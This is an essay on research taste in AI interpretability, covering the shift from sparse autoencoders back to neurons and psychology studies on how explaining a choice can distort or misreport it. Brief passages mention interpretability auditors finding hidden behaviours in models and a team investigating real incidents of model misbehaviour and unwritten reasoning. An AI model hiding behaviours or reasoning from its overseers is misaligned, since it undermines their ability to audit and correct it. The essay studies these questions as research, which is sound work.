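Ngo then complained that much of AI safety had a "marginalist" mindset and had given up on solving alignment. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who is thanked in the post for having been right early about many of its points, objected that some people believe modest approaches can greatly reduce the risk. He thought the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way.

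When Shah questioned him, Ngo decided that he had mixed up two complaints under the word "marginalist". The first was that some people were no longer trying to make models more aligned, and were doing work that mainly served to persuade politicians. The second was that others were trying, but as engineers looking for something that works, while Ngo wanted scientists looking for principles. He thought engineering could reduce the risk only if people got lucky, and could easily do harm. He added to his original comment that most of it was not about Nanda's team.

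Shah restated his claim in terms of engineering, and pointed out that Ngo's definition of engineering included a lot of what most people would call science. He thought they really disagreed about whether engineering approaches could be expected to reduce the risk. If they can, a two-week project with a clear test is a sensible use of time. Otherwise, finishing even a hundred such projects won't help much. Better taste in experiments could not settle this disagreement, because it is about the world.

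Shah had also assumed from Ngo's writing that Ngo thought an AI catastrophe more likely than not, but Ngo put the chance below 50%. Shah still found this combination of views odd, but conceded that his "wordless inference was overconfident in hindsight". He had misjudged a colleague whose work he knew well, and he found out because they both stated their views.

Wei Dai agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important science, but saw this as part of the problem, since curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried them both. Dai hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, partly because solving problems company leaders can already see might speed up the release of dangerous systems. More generally, Dai doubted that largely wordless curiosity could involve enough reasoning to produce good strategy consistently. Habits and virtues may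 have worked when the world changed slowly and people could learn from their mistakes, but Dai did not expect them to work on the first try in a world that changes fast.

Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it began to chase "more legible metrics". He admitted that it is easy to explain history this way after the fact. He also asked Dai for cases where explicit strategic reasoning had made things go well. Dai found it hard to think of really good ones, which Dai attributed to humans being so bad at that kind of reasoning. Ngo replied that if so, people should look for strategies that require less of it. This seems fair, but it doesn't show that curiosity does better. By the end, both had offered only examples that the other could dispute.

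Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course in public when most people "pivot quietly". But he thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He blamed a "genius worship culture" in the community for letting one approach dominate for years, and he named Chris Olah in particular. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research problems, because he was sceptical of it.

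Unlike most critics, he had therefore put his scepticism on record before the results came in. Leaving a topic off a list is a weak prediction, though, because it doesn't specify what will fail or when. He also gave no evidence that people chose autoencoders out of deference. The DeepMind team recalls choosing them because they looked like a way to read any activation.

### A return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computations about as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. This means researchers might not need the autoencoder, which is a second network. An essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire brought the idea to a much wider public in October.

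In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a set of connections in an image model, InceptionV1, that appeared to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. This was the only such example they published and the only one he ever saw.

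He also went back to the model's last layer, where he and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he gave the network less capacity, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, but he did not see it start responding to unrelated things as well.

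He estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. (Each neuron has two poles, because its activation can be positive or negative.) He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations researchers count and on what they regard as one thing. He gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it had two unrelated jobs.

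*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some unimpressed reactions collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and agreed that some people had taken his claims too far.

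Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's specialised sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that would activate a neuron from random text. Cammarata co-authored the paper, so it isn't an independent check on his essay.

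Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, came to similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

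*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* then tested neurons on the sort of tasks DeepMind had recommended. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no extra training and are sometimes as good as the alternatives, which is useful but far from a complete understanding of a model.

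How much this helps people understand large models is still uncertain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on lost accuracy. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has one clear function, nobody can read through 286,000 of them to explain one token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

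Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on fully decomposing models into parts that people can understand, but now puts more effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says this is because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and because the team has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. The team still does some basic science, but even the researchers whom DeepMind thought could be trusted with open-ended exploration now give more weight to near-term usefulness.

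### Which judgments were at fault

People working on sparse autoencoders had a stated argument for them, so the method is not simply a case of taste leading a field astray. They argued that networks pack unrelated concepts together, which makes neurons unreadable, so researchers need a second network to unpack the concepts, and that better reconstruction means better unpacking. DeepMind's proxy tasks cast doubt on the last step, and Cammarata disputes the first. Both steps were in print for years, and the method came with a score that anyone could calculate. The score may even have made things worse by giving researchers something to improve that measured little about safety.

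Writing the argument down made it possible to find the weak step later. Cammarata could name the circuit he had misread and say that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a second example. A reader could have asked for one in 2020. If Hendrycks is right about deference, people may not have asked because they trusted the researchers who found the first. The same thing could happen with neurons, since within days admirers were calling Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year.

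Defenders of taste can point out that Cammarata reached his 2026 conclusions by spending many months looking at neurons, with no obvious proxy task at the start. A strict two-week limit might have stopped him, though DeepMind's version would have let him continue if he could show early progress, and a retrained InceptionV1 would probably have counted. But his judgment also led to the original mistake. He studied some of the same neurons in 2019 and 2026 and came to opposite conclusions, presumably feeling both times that he understood them.

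Nobody can tell from one episode how often taste succeeds. No comparable team spent 2024 following Ngo's advice, or using proxy tasks from the beginning, so nobody knows what DeepMind gave up by working on autoencoders. People also wrote about this programme because it changed direction so publicly, and the team's account of its mistakes comes from people who now favour a different approach. The verdict on the science has also changed twice in three years. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next by labelling neurons.

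## Whether explaining a judgment makes it worse

DeepMind's interpretability team lets researchers follow a hunch for a couple of weeks before they have to show results. Defenders of taste think this delay helps because someone who has to explain a hunch too early may talk themselves out of it. Psychologists have looked for this effect since the 1980s, mostly by asking students to explain why they like something and then checking whether they make worse choices.

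### Jam, courses and posters

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports the best-known of these experiments. In it, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. Everyone then rated the jams, and Wilson and Schooler compared the ratings with those of trained tasters at Consumer Reports magazine.

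The ratings of students who had not explained themselves agreed fairly well with the experts', with a correlation of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). For students who had given reasons, the correlation was 0.11. These figures appear in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who doubt that the experiment shows as much as people think.

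Wilson and Schooler then gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses. This time the experts were students who had already taken the courses. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course, another rated how much each piece of information affected their interest, and a third only read the information. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the third's, though writing reasons had the weaker effect. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, the students who wrote reasons did not rate the courses significantly differently from those who only read, but they were less likely to register for the highly rated ones.

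Wilson and Schooler think that people who rate every attribute notice that each option has good and bad points, so the options start to look alike. This is a problem for replacing taste with a scoring form, since a form that makes reviewers rate every attribute of a proposal resembles the condition that did the most harm. A page of free-form reasons is closer to the condition that did less harm.

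A student who disagrees with Consumer Reports about jam may not have made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and tried the better test of whether people were happy with what they chose. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, which were a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including two captioned photographs of cats. Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Then all the women picked one to take home.

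Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. An experimenter telephoned about 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster, whether they planned to keep it and how much they liked it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied.

### How a list of reasons can change a preference

Wilson and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people often can't tell exactly why they like a painting. When asked, they give reasons that are easy to put into words and sound plausible, which may not be what caused the feeling. Then they adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. Over the next few weeks they forget the reasons and their old preference returns, but they still have the cat poster they chose.

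The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, though almost nobody in the other group wanted one. The opinion implied by a woman's reasons also predicted her ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

Newell and Shanks suggest that people in the jam experiment may have wanted to look consistent. That seems less likely in the poster experiment, because the experimenter threw the written reasons in a bin and the women put their anonymous ratings in a covered box. Newell and Shanks also point out that most of the jam tasters tried all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so they may have been relying on muddled memories. Five people in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each taste and agreed better with the experts, but five is too few to settle the matter.

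In the poster study, the 14 women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster, such as a Monet, were somewhat less satisfied than the women who chose one without giving reasons. Worse choices don't explain this well, because both groups chose art posters. The difference may be chance, given such small groups, or explaining may have reduced satisfaction in some other way.

The account also assumes that the original preference was good. This is a fair assumption for posters, because a poster only has to please its owner. But a researcher's first impression of which project matters could easily be wrong, and then being argued out of it would do no harm.

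Sports forecasts are a closer comparison, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about their reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games than people who went with their gut. But in Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiment, some of the 153 students spent four minutes listing reasons for and against four apartments, and this did not significantly change their ratings.

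### Describing a face

Polanyi thought that people who attend to the separate features of a face may stop seeing whose face it is. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported something similar, which they called verbal overshadowing. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs than those who didn't. Lane and Schooler's explanation, in *Skimming the surface* (2004), is that describing a face focuses people on its features at the expense of the relations between them, which are harder to put into words.

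Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect, and some found none. Alogna and colleagues therefore organised a much larger test, reported in *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Teams in 31 laboratories registered their plans in advance, used the original video and line-up, and found a difference of only 4 points.

By then one laboratory had noticed a mistake in the instructions. Participants described the robber as soon as the video ended, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. In the original experiment, which the organisers meant to copy, participants did the crossword first and described the robber just before the line-up. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the test in that order, the difference was 16 points, and all of them found an effect in the same direction.

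The effect is real, and it depends heavily on timing. But swapping the tasks changed both the delay before people described what they had seen and the delay between the description and the test, so the experiment can't distinguish two explanations. Describing may do harm only for a few minutes afterwards, in which case a researcher who writes a rationale on Monday and decides on Friday has little to worry about. Or the harm may come from describing something after the memory of it has started to fade. Waiting until Friday wouldn't help then, and she would do better to write the hunch down at once.

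It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory of him. Among people who got the answer wrong, those who had written a description were more likely than the others to say that the robber wasn't there rather than accuse an innocent man. They may have become more cautious about picking anyone, which would have led to more mistakes because the robber was in every line-up.

### Puzzles that need a sudden insight

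In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) tested whether explaining gets in the way of solving problems, which is closer to research than recognising a robber is. They used insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one well-known example, a boy is hurt in a car crash that kills his father. The doctor at the hospital looks at him and says, "This child is my son!" The answer is that the doctor is his mother.

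Schooler and colleagues interrupted students two minutes into each problem. Some wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. Including problems solved before the interruption, the writers solved 36% and the crossword group 46%, even though the writers had an extra minute and a half to think about each problem they were interrupted on. A second experiment found almost the same gap. In that experiment, students who weren't interrupted did about as well as the crossword group, which ruled out the possibility that the crossword had helped by providing a rest.

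In two further experiments, students thought aloud as they worked. This badly hurt their performance on insight problems, by 35 points in one case, but barely affected their performance on problems they could solve step by step. When the experimenters warned students that they might be stuck in the wrong approach, thinking aloud hurt them on both kinds of problem, perhaps because they had started searching for a hidden trick in the step-by-step ones.

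K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the method of recording people's thoughts as they work, argued that thinking aloud slows people down without changing how they think, but accepted that asking them for reasons can change it. A later experiment by Ball and colleagues partly supports them. People who thought aloud were still behind on insight problems past the halfway point but had caught up by the end. An alignment researcher with six months has time to work more slowly, provided the project isn't cancelled before she catches up.

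### The claim that not thinking is better

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them. In a typical experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars, one fact at a time and in random order. Before choosing the best car, some thought carefully about the decision while others solved anagrams. In one study, 60% of the anagram solvers chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, which is no better than guessing.

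Other psychologists often failed to reproduce this result, which would have favored trusting taste. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for the conditions in which it would appear and reported more failures. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) then tested almost 400 people and combined the results with those of earlier experiments. About 60% of their participants chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. The earlier evidence came mostly from small studies, and their paper, *On making the right choice*, concludes that "there exists no reliable support" for the claim.

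Dijksterhuis has not accepted this kind of criticism, and in a reply to Newell and Shanks, he and colleagues including Holland and Veling (2014) accused them of choosing their evidence selectively. He and Loran Nordgren also make a more modest claim that the failed replications don't affect. They argue in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* that too much thinking makes people's preferences less consistent.

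The original experiments were also rather unfair to participants who deliberated, because they had to work from memory and for a fixed time. Deliberating participants chose better when Thorsteinson and Withrow gave them a memory aid. In Payne and colleagues' study of gambles, people who could think for as long as they liked did at least as well as people who had been distracted, and better when the choice required a trade-off. Researchers comparing projects normally have notes and can stop when they want.

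### When explaining helps

Explaining can also improve people's thinking. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues, schoolchildren who explained to themselves each sentence of a text about blood circulation learned more than children who read the text twice, partly because explaining exposed gaps in their understanding. A researcher who writes out a theory of impact may find a missing step in the same way.

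Expecting to justify a judgment can also improve it. Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers had answered a personality test. As Schooler and colleagues note, participants who thought, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their predictions reasoned in more complex ways and were more accurate. Those who learned this only after seeing the evidence did not improve in the same way.

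In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only in fairly special circumstances. People must know from the start that they will have to explain how they reached a judgment, and the audience must be well informed and have views they don't know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Grant applicants are often in both situations, because they have read the funder's criteria and have usually settled on a project before they open the form.

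People who know a subject well seem to be less affected by explaining their judgments. In the poster study, giving reasons mainly affected women who had taken few art courses, though the difference between them and the other women was not statistically reliable. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who knew little about politics changed their opinions after explaining them, while people who knew a lot did not. Wilson and colleagues think this is because an expert's beliefs mostly support the same judgment, so it matters less which of them come to mind. Newell and Shanks add that expert tasters have a vocabulary for what they taste.

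An experienced interpretability researcher has words for much of what she notices in her work, but alignment is a young field, and she may not yet have words for what seems odd about a new model. Junior researchers have even fewer words, and managers and funders ask them most often to explain their judgments.

### What changes when the choice takes weeks

The students in these experiments had a few minutes to think and learned nothing new in that time. More time spent on reasons may not help by itself, since Wilson and colleagues report that people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. But a researcher deciding between the hidden-goal project and the Assistant project can also get new evidence. After writing down her reasons, she can try something for a few days, talk to a colleague and change her mind.

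She can also correct a mistake. Suppose she talks herself out of the Assistant project because the hidden-goal project is easier to describe. If she is like the students, her original preference will return within a few weeks, when she has hardly started. She can switch projects then, unless a funder holds her to the proposal.

Some parts of the choice are probably safer to explain than others. The researcher can work out in steps whether a planted goal resembles one that arose by itself, and thinking aloud did little harm to people's performance on problems of that kind. A hunch such as "There's something odd about that character" is more like recognising a face or being about to see the answer to a puzzle. If explanation damages any part of research, it is likely to be this kind of hunch. Nobody seems to have tested this on researchers choosing problems, so it is a guess based on studies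 of people judging jams, identifying robbers and solving riddles.

Asking researchers to explain a decision only after they have made it may still affect the decision, because people who know they will have to explain, as grant applicants do, may start preparing early. In the first insight experiment, students who expected to write about their strategies solved slightly fewer problems even before they were interrupted, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

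A simple precaution is to record the hunch before explaining it. The researcher could score each project out of ten, write her reasons, then score the projects again. If the Assistant project's score falls from eight to five, she can ask whether she found a real flaw or just couldn't think of anything to write.

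## Whether researchers know why they chose a problem

A researcher who scores a project before and after writing down her reasons can find out whether the writing changed her mind, but not whether those reasons are what first drew her to the project. She may have confabulated them, in which case she would believe them as firmly as true ones. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how often people confabulate their reasons.

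### Stockings and swinging cords

In the 1970s, psychologists posing as market researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone said no when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered.

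In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded from many experiments that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They proposed that people explain a choice by thinking of something that would plausibly cause it, much as they would explain a stranger's choice. The explanation is right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

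An older experiment they describe is closer to research. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Some said the idea had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. When Maier gave some people a useless hint first, all of them credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped.

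Nisbett and Wilson said they chose most of their test situations because they expected people to get the causes wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. A researcher choosing between the hidden-goal project and the Assistant project also has many real differences to report, unlike the shoppers, who were comparing identical stockings.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection: sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection is properly concerned with the process. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she looked along the row and the last pair seemed softest, without knowing that it seemed softest because of its position. But a colleague who asks why a project seems promising usually wants to know what caused that impression.

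### Defending a choice they had not made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

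The trick also works on opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey about moral questions, then used a glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of participants accepted at least one, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. They noticed more often when they held a strong view, but still missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers.

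Comparing two pieces of unfamiliar text is more like reviewing research proposals. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers, a task that companies use to train language models. Some of the rejected answers were then presented to participants as the ones they had chosen, and they noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

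However, people may notice more than they say. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about one swap in ten at the time, but afterwards said they had noticed more than half. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs and had five seconds to look at each result. They reported 56% of the swaps straight away. Once they knew about the trick, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and their pupils had widened even when they said nothing. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the wrong picture with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it.

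When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original photographs, people could later pick out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, so some of the blindness is probably real. Funders should also worry about the people who noticed a swap and kept quiet, because they gave plausible reasons for a choice they knew wasn't theirs when they thought the situation required it. An applicant filling in a "pathways for impact" box is in much the same position.

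A researcher who spends weeks choosing a project will not forget which one she picked. The experiments show that people can easily produce a convincing reason that did not cause their choice, but not how often they do this when nobody has tricked them.

### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they paid attention to if they are asked while it is still in mind. They have to infer the answer if they never noticed the thing in question, such as the position of a stocking in a row, or if the question is general and asked long afterwards. A researcher who fills in a grant form in October may have to reconstruct why she liked a project in March, so a note she made in March would be better evidence of her reasons.

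Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to improve people's reports by changing the questions. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After one of the three swaps, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first and questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?", but never "why". Students detected 80% of the swaps when they were interviewed and 33% when they were not. Interviewed students also described what they had done while choosing, such as zooming in on the mouth or imagining how the woman would react if they said hello, whereas without the interview they mostly described the face, for example by saying that the woman was smiling.

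The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, and spending half an hour recalling one face would help most people notice a different one. People can also remember a face without knowing what made it attractive. Even so, a colleague could use the method to ask a researcher what she was looking at when the Assistant project first seemed promising. If she remembers an odd graph, they can both look at it.

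Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can know a great deal about their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The researchers compared these reports with the real weights, which they worked out from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, guessed the weights less well, so the choosers were probably doing more than observing their own behaviour. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

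These participants had the nine attributes in front of them and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Research problems don't come with such a list, and a researcher who wrote one might leave off "I already know how to do this". Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and participants who thought they had good insight into themselves were no more accurate than the rest.

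### Importance or comfort

A researcher who trusts her taste assumes that a project feels promising because it is important. It might instead feel promising because she is comfortable with its methods, and she may not be able to tell the difference.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people mistook an effect for its cause. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They said these traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them find the traits irritating. Similarly, a researcher's enjoyment of taking models apart might lead her to think the work is important, while she believes that she enjoys it because it is important.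 Someone who had followed Olah's advice and become excited about a problem because it was important would probably feel the same.

Careful thought doesn't necessarily expose the mistake. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want a particular conclusion, rather than an accurate one, still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. But the wish influences which memories they search and which evidence they examine closely. They don't notice this, so they feel objective. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference.

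Researchers can easily reason this way when choosing a problem, because there is so little evidence to contradict them. An interpretability researcher could list five honest reasons for her favourite method without ever having looked for a reason against it.

A colleague might be able to find out what drives a researcher's hunches by using the method Morris and colleagues used. The colleague could write forty short project descriptions that vary in importance and in how well they fit the researcher's skills, then ask her how promising each one feels. If her ratings follow the fit with her skills, she has found out something she might not have learned through introspection. Other people would have to judge the projects' importance, and they may well disagree.

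### What scientists say about their own work

Historians can sometimes check a scientist's account against the scientist's notebooks. Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that when he began his first notebook on species in 1837, he collected facts "without any theory", but the notebook is full of theories about how species change. He may have forgotten this after almost forty years, or he may have wanted to look cautious.

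The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists on different sides of a dispute over how cells produce energy. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), they report that the scientists tended to say experiments had led them to their own views, but attributed their opponents' views to ambition, stubbornness or personality. People on both sides did this, so some of them were probably leaving something out when they explained their own views.

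Darwin was describing his method, and the biochemists were describing their beliefs. Nobody seems to have run a similar check on scientists' accounts of why they chose a problem. Such a check would be difficult because there is rarely an independent record of what first attracted them to the problem.

### Reasons as causes and reasons as arguments

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. He told this story in 1890, twenty-five years after publishing the structure, and some historians doubt it. Chemists can ignore whether the story is true, since they accepted the ring because it explained how many forms certain benzene compounds take.

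Readers can take a theory of impact in the same two ways, as a report of what caused the choice or as an argument for the project. Suppose a researcher picked the hidden-goal project because her best friend works on it, and made up the five steps afterwards. A funder who reads them to learn how she thinks will get the wrong idea. But her motives don't affect whether planted goals resemble goals that arise by themselves, and a critic can still test that step.

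A written rationale is therefore not a reliable record of a researcher's judgment, because she may have confabulated it, but that is a poor reason not to ask for one. Confabulation is a more serious problem when she says only "This feels promising", because her colleagues then have to assume that her feeling depends on how important the problem is, and she can't confirm that by introspection.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning is better suited to argument than to self-knowledge. *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) proposes that it evolved to help people persuade one another and decide when to be persuaded. Mercier and Sperber expect people to be biased and easily satisfied when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they judge someone else's. Mercier later tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall, using another swap. Participants solved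 logic problems and explained their answers, then judged what they thought were other people's explanations, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and were more likely to do so if their answer had been wrong.

If this carries over to research, researchers are bad at checking their own theories of impact, and a colleague who would rather fund something else is much better at it. But reviewers of alignment proposals don't have right answers to guide them, as there were for the logic problems.

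A sound argument for a project doesn't show that the project was the best choice. A clever researcher could write a decent case for any of ten projects and submit only the case for her favourite. A funder could make this harder by also asking her to write the best case for a project she turned down.

What caused a researcher to choose a problem still matters when a funder is relying on her judgment. A funder who gives her two months to follow a hunch has no full argument to check, and is betting that a problem's importance influences her hunches. Asking her why she has this hunch or how sure she is won't settle that. The funder would need to know how her earlier hunches turned out.

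## How scientists choose problems in practice

Sociologists first studied problem choice by asking scientists about it. In 1978 Harriet Zuckerman argued in *Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science* that the theories scientists already accept make some problems look worth solving and others dull or even illegitimate. She had earlier found that more than half of American Nobel laureates had trained or worked under an older laureate. Those she interviewed said they had learned standards and a sense of good problems from these mentors, more than facts. In 1983 Busch, Lacy and Sachs surveyed agricultural scientists about the criteria they used to choose their research.

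Scientists may confabulate such answers, and may not realise that a problem attracted them mainly because they already had the right equipment. More recent studies look at what scientists published instead of what they say about it.

### Old links and new ones

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) builds a network of chemicals from nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals once an article has mentioned both. The American Sociological Review published the study in 2015.

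Of the links between chemicals in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated a known link, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed over the period, although the ratio of untried to known links grew from 22 to 188. Most untried links are probably not worth testing, but Foster and colleagues still think scientists were missing opportunities.

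Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations within three years, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. Citation counts varied more among the riskier articles, many of which received few citations.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often such projects fail. If p is the chance that a project ends in a publication, a scientist who cares only about citations should try a new link when

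p(new) × 11.00 > p(repeat) × 8.38

This means the new project has to be at least 76% as likely to succeed as the repeat. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real odds are lower than these figures, so the cautious choice is usually better, but they couldn't measure the odds because failed projects don't produce articles.

Foster and colleagues looked at winners of 137 scientific prizes and found that their articles introduced new chemicals, and some kinds of new links between chemicals, more often than other scientists' articles did. This could mean that good taste leads scientists to take the right risks. But Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the winners may have started a larger number of risky projects, had more foresight, or been luckier.

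In a companion study, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues examined how quickly scientists could have uncovered such a network if they had chosen different experiments. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and compared how many experiments each needed. Real scientists concentrated on well-studied, central molecules, and did so more as their field got older. The efficient strategies became riskier over time and involved searching for more distant connections. The researchers also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery.

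In this model, a strategy is good if it uncovers the network with few experiments. By that standard, a chemist who spends ten years on insulin because diabetics need it may look inefficient. The study is therefore better evidence that scientists crowd into similar problems than that any particular scientist chose badly.

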